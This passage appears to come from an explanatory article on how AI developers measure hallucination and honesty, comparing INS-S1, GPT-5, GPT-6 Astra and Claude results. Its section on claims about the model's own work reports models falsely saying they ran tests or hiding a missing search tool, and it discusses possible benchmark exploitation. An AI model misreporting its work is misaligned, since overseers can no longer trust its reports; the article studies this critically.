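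Ant Group also ran a blind comparison on real customer questions, which is better evidence for this use. The company fine-tuned INS-S1-235B and Qwen3-235B for its assistant and compared their answers:

| | Qwen3-235B | INS-S1-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality rate | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| Professional rate | 83.2% | 87.1% |
| Preferred or tied | 50.4% | 59.3% |
| Average length | 258 | 262 |

The failure rate for factuality fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, a reduction of about 28%. Answers were almost the same length, so INS-S1 didn't improve by writing less. The reduction is much smaller than the 79% under HHEM, and the 7.5% failure rate is more than ten times the headline rate of 0.6%. The two tests use different models, questions and definitions, so the gap doesn't prove that INS-S1 exploited HHEM. But a customer who relied on the headline rate would greatly underestimate how often errors occur.

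### Correct and incorrect claims in ChatGPT

General assistants answer a much wider range of questions than medical or insurance models, and their developers tend to report only the final result. In its system card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI measured factual errors on prompts from real ChatGPT use, with web browsing switched on. Unusually, it also counted the correct claims in each answer. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from OpenAI's averages.

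| Model | Share of claims that were incorrect | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims per answer than o3 and only 0.5 fewer correct ones. Most of the drop in errors came from better accuracy rather than from fewer claims, since an answer with as many claims as GPT-5's but o3's accuracy would have contained about 6.6 correct claims instead of 7.2. The improvement also reversed an earlier setback, as OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1, on questions about people.

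The main version of GPT-5 shows a less favourable trade-off. Compared with GPT-4o, it made about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims per answer but 0.9 fewer correct ones. Shortening GPT-4o's answers to the same number of claims, with no change in accuracy, would have left about 5.7 correct claims, close to the 5.9 that GPT-5 made. The lower error rate is still an improvement, especially as major errors fell by almost half, but much of the drop in the number of errors came from making fewer claims, which the percentages alone do not show.

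### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI now tests its models on conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. For GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI used two measures:

- the response-level hallucination rate, which is the share of answers with any factual error
- the share of answers that repeat the particular error the user had flagged

Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than the baseline, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The improvement was especially large when the model had little time to reason.

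These conversations are more realistic than requests for biographies, and they focus on mistakes that mattered enough for someone to report. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the conversations were chosen for their errors. This selection can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and their errors are unrelated. A developer collects the questions that the older model got wrong and asks both models again. If the older model repeats its errors 70% of the time, its error rate on this set is 70%, while the newer model's is still 10%. The newer model appears to make a seventh as many errors, although the two models are equally accurate overall.

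The size of this effect depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from the baseline model or its close relatives. OpenAI recognises a similar problem in its jailbreak tests, where earlier models do badly partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them. A fairer test of factual accuracy would include conversations flagged by users of the new model and a random sample of unflagged conversations.

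Users can flag only the errors they notice. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, preference training made wrong answers more convincing, and people accepted more of them. If the same happens in a deployed assistant, a test built from the errors users flag will miss the most persuasive ones.

The response-level rate also favours short answers, for the same reason that a binary reward does. Neither of the two measures counts correct claims, unlike the figures for GPT-5. Some evidence from medical questions suggests that Astra didn't improve by giving shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' use of AI, its answers were about as long as Sol's, averaging 3,185 characters against 3,228, and its score before any adjustment for length rose from 64.1 to 68.2.

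OpenAI has kept the test for later models. It appears in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, OpenAI advertises a "significant step up on factuality". Using the same test makes the releases easier to compare. But if OpenAI chooses between versions of a model partly by their scores, those scores will gradually become a less reliable guide to accuracy in other conversations.

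The choice of prompts can change the apparent size of an improvement. According to *Public evidence library*, a website that collects public claims and the evidence for them, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. Inaccurate claims fell by 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged. Both percentages are relative, so they don't show how many errors remain. A 52.5% reduction could mean that hallucinated claims fell from 20% of all claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%.

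### Claims about the model's own work

An assistant that writes programs or searches the web also makes claims about what it has done, and may falsely say that it ran a test. OpenAI measured how often models misrepresented their work on programming tasks, including by reporting actions or checks they hadn't completed. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the model had to answer a question that normally requires a search, without a working search tool. Sol failed to mention in its final message that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra.

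OpenAI deliberately chose programming tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and ran the tests without an instruction that its products use to discourage it, so the rates in normal use should be lower. Here too, the ratios alone don't show how common the behaviour is.

These claims are easier to check than most facts about the world, because the system can keep a complete record of the model's actions. If a model says that it ran a test, a checker with access to the log can see whether it did. The checker would rarely have to guess, so a heavy penalty would be less likely to discourage true statements. However, the checker could still miss a misleading account of what the test showed.

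### Anthropic's tests of honesty

Anthropic reports different measures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for two tests. One measures how often the model responds honestly to a question with a false premise instead of accepting the premise. The other, MASK, pressures the model to assert something it believes to be false.

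| Model | Honest response to false premises | Honest under pressure (MASK) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 90.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% | 95.4% |

According to the summary, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored worse on MASK than their predecessors, and Mythos Preview reversed the decline. Newer models are therefore not always more honest. Anthropic had also made the false-premise test harder, so its results aren't comparable with those in earlier system cards.

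These figures can't show whether Claude hallucinates less than OpenAI's models. A model that rejects every false premise and resists all pressure to lie can still give a wrong date that it has learned, and an accurate model might go along with a user's mistake. Anthropic separately tests for input hallucinations, in which the model claims to have tools it lacks or invents the contents of a missing file. These tests are closer to OpenAI's test with the broken search tool, though the prompts and scoring differ.

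### What caused the improvement

Comparing two finished products doesn't show why the newer model makes fewer errors, because they usually differ in size, training data, use of search and amount of reasoning as well as in the reward. OpenAI says that its work on aligning Astra ranged from the composition of the initial training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Any part of this work could have made Astra's answers more accurate, and so could a general increase in the model's knowledge.

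Astra's advantage on flagged conversations was largest at low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning probably isn't the main explanation for it. The GPT-5 comparison allowed browsing, so some of the difference may come from better searching or better use of the pages found. Search had a very large effect in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. OpenAI could separate the effect of browsing from other causes by repeating the test with browsing switched off.

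The training data might account for much of the fall in INS-S1's HHEM rate. Before any reinforcement learning, the Ant Group researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on examples that taught it to select relevant evidence, summarise faithfully, check its own text and refuse when the evidence was missing. Its factuality score rose from 74.8 to 88.4 out of 100, more than halving the gap to a perfect score. If fine-tuning reduced the HHEM rate in the same proportion, the rate would have fallen from 2.8% to about 1.3% before the penalties had any effect, leaving them to account for only about 0.7 of the total fall of 2.2 percentage points. This is only an illustration, because the model and the test were different, but the published comparison with Qwen3-32B can't rule out such a split.

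InstructGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 even though its RLHF stage had raised the rate. Anyone who compared only those two models could easily have credited RLHF with the improvement.

Baichuan's comparison is more informative because it includes a version of M3 trained without the factuality reward. Even so, M3 was trained in several stages, in which specialist models learned different skills and a single model then learned from all of them. Repeating the whole process several times would show how much the results vary by chance, but would be very expensive for a model of this size. It would be cheaper to train smaller versions with and without the penalty, measure both errors and correct claims, and check whether the full-sized model shows a similar pattern.
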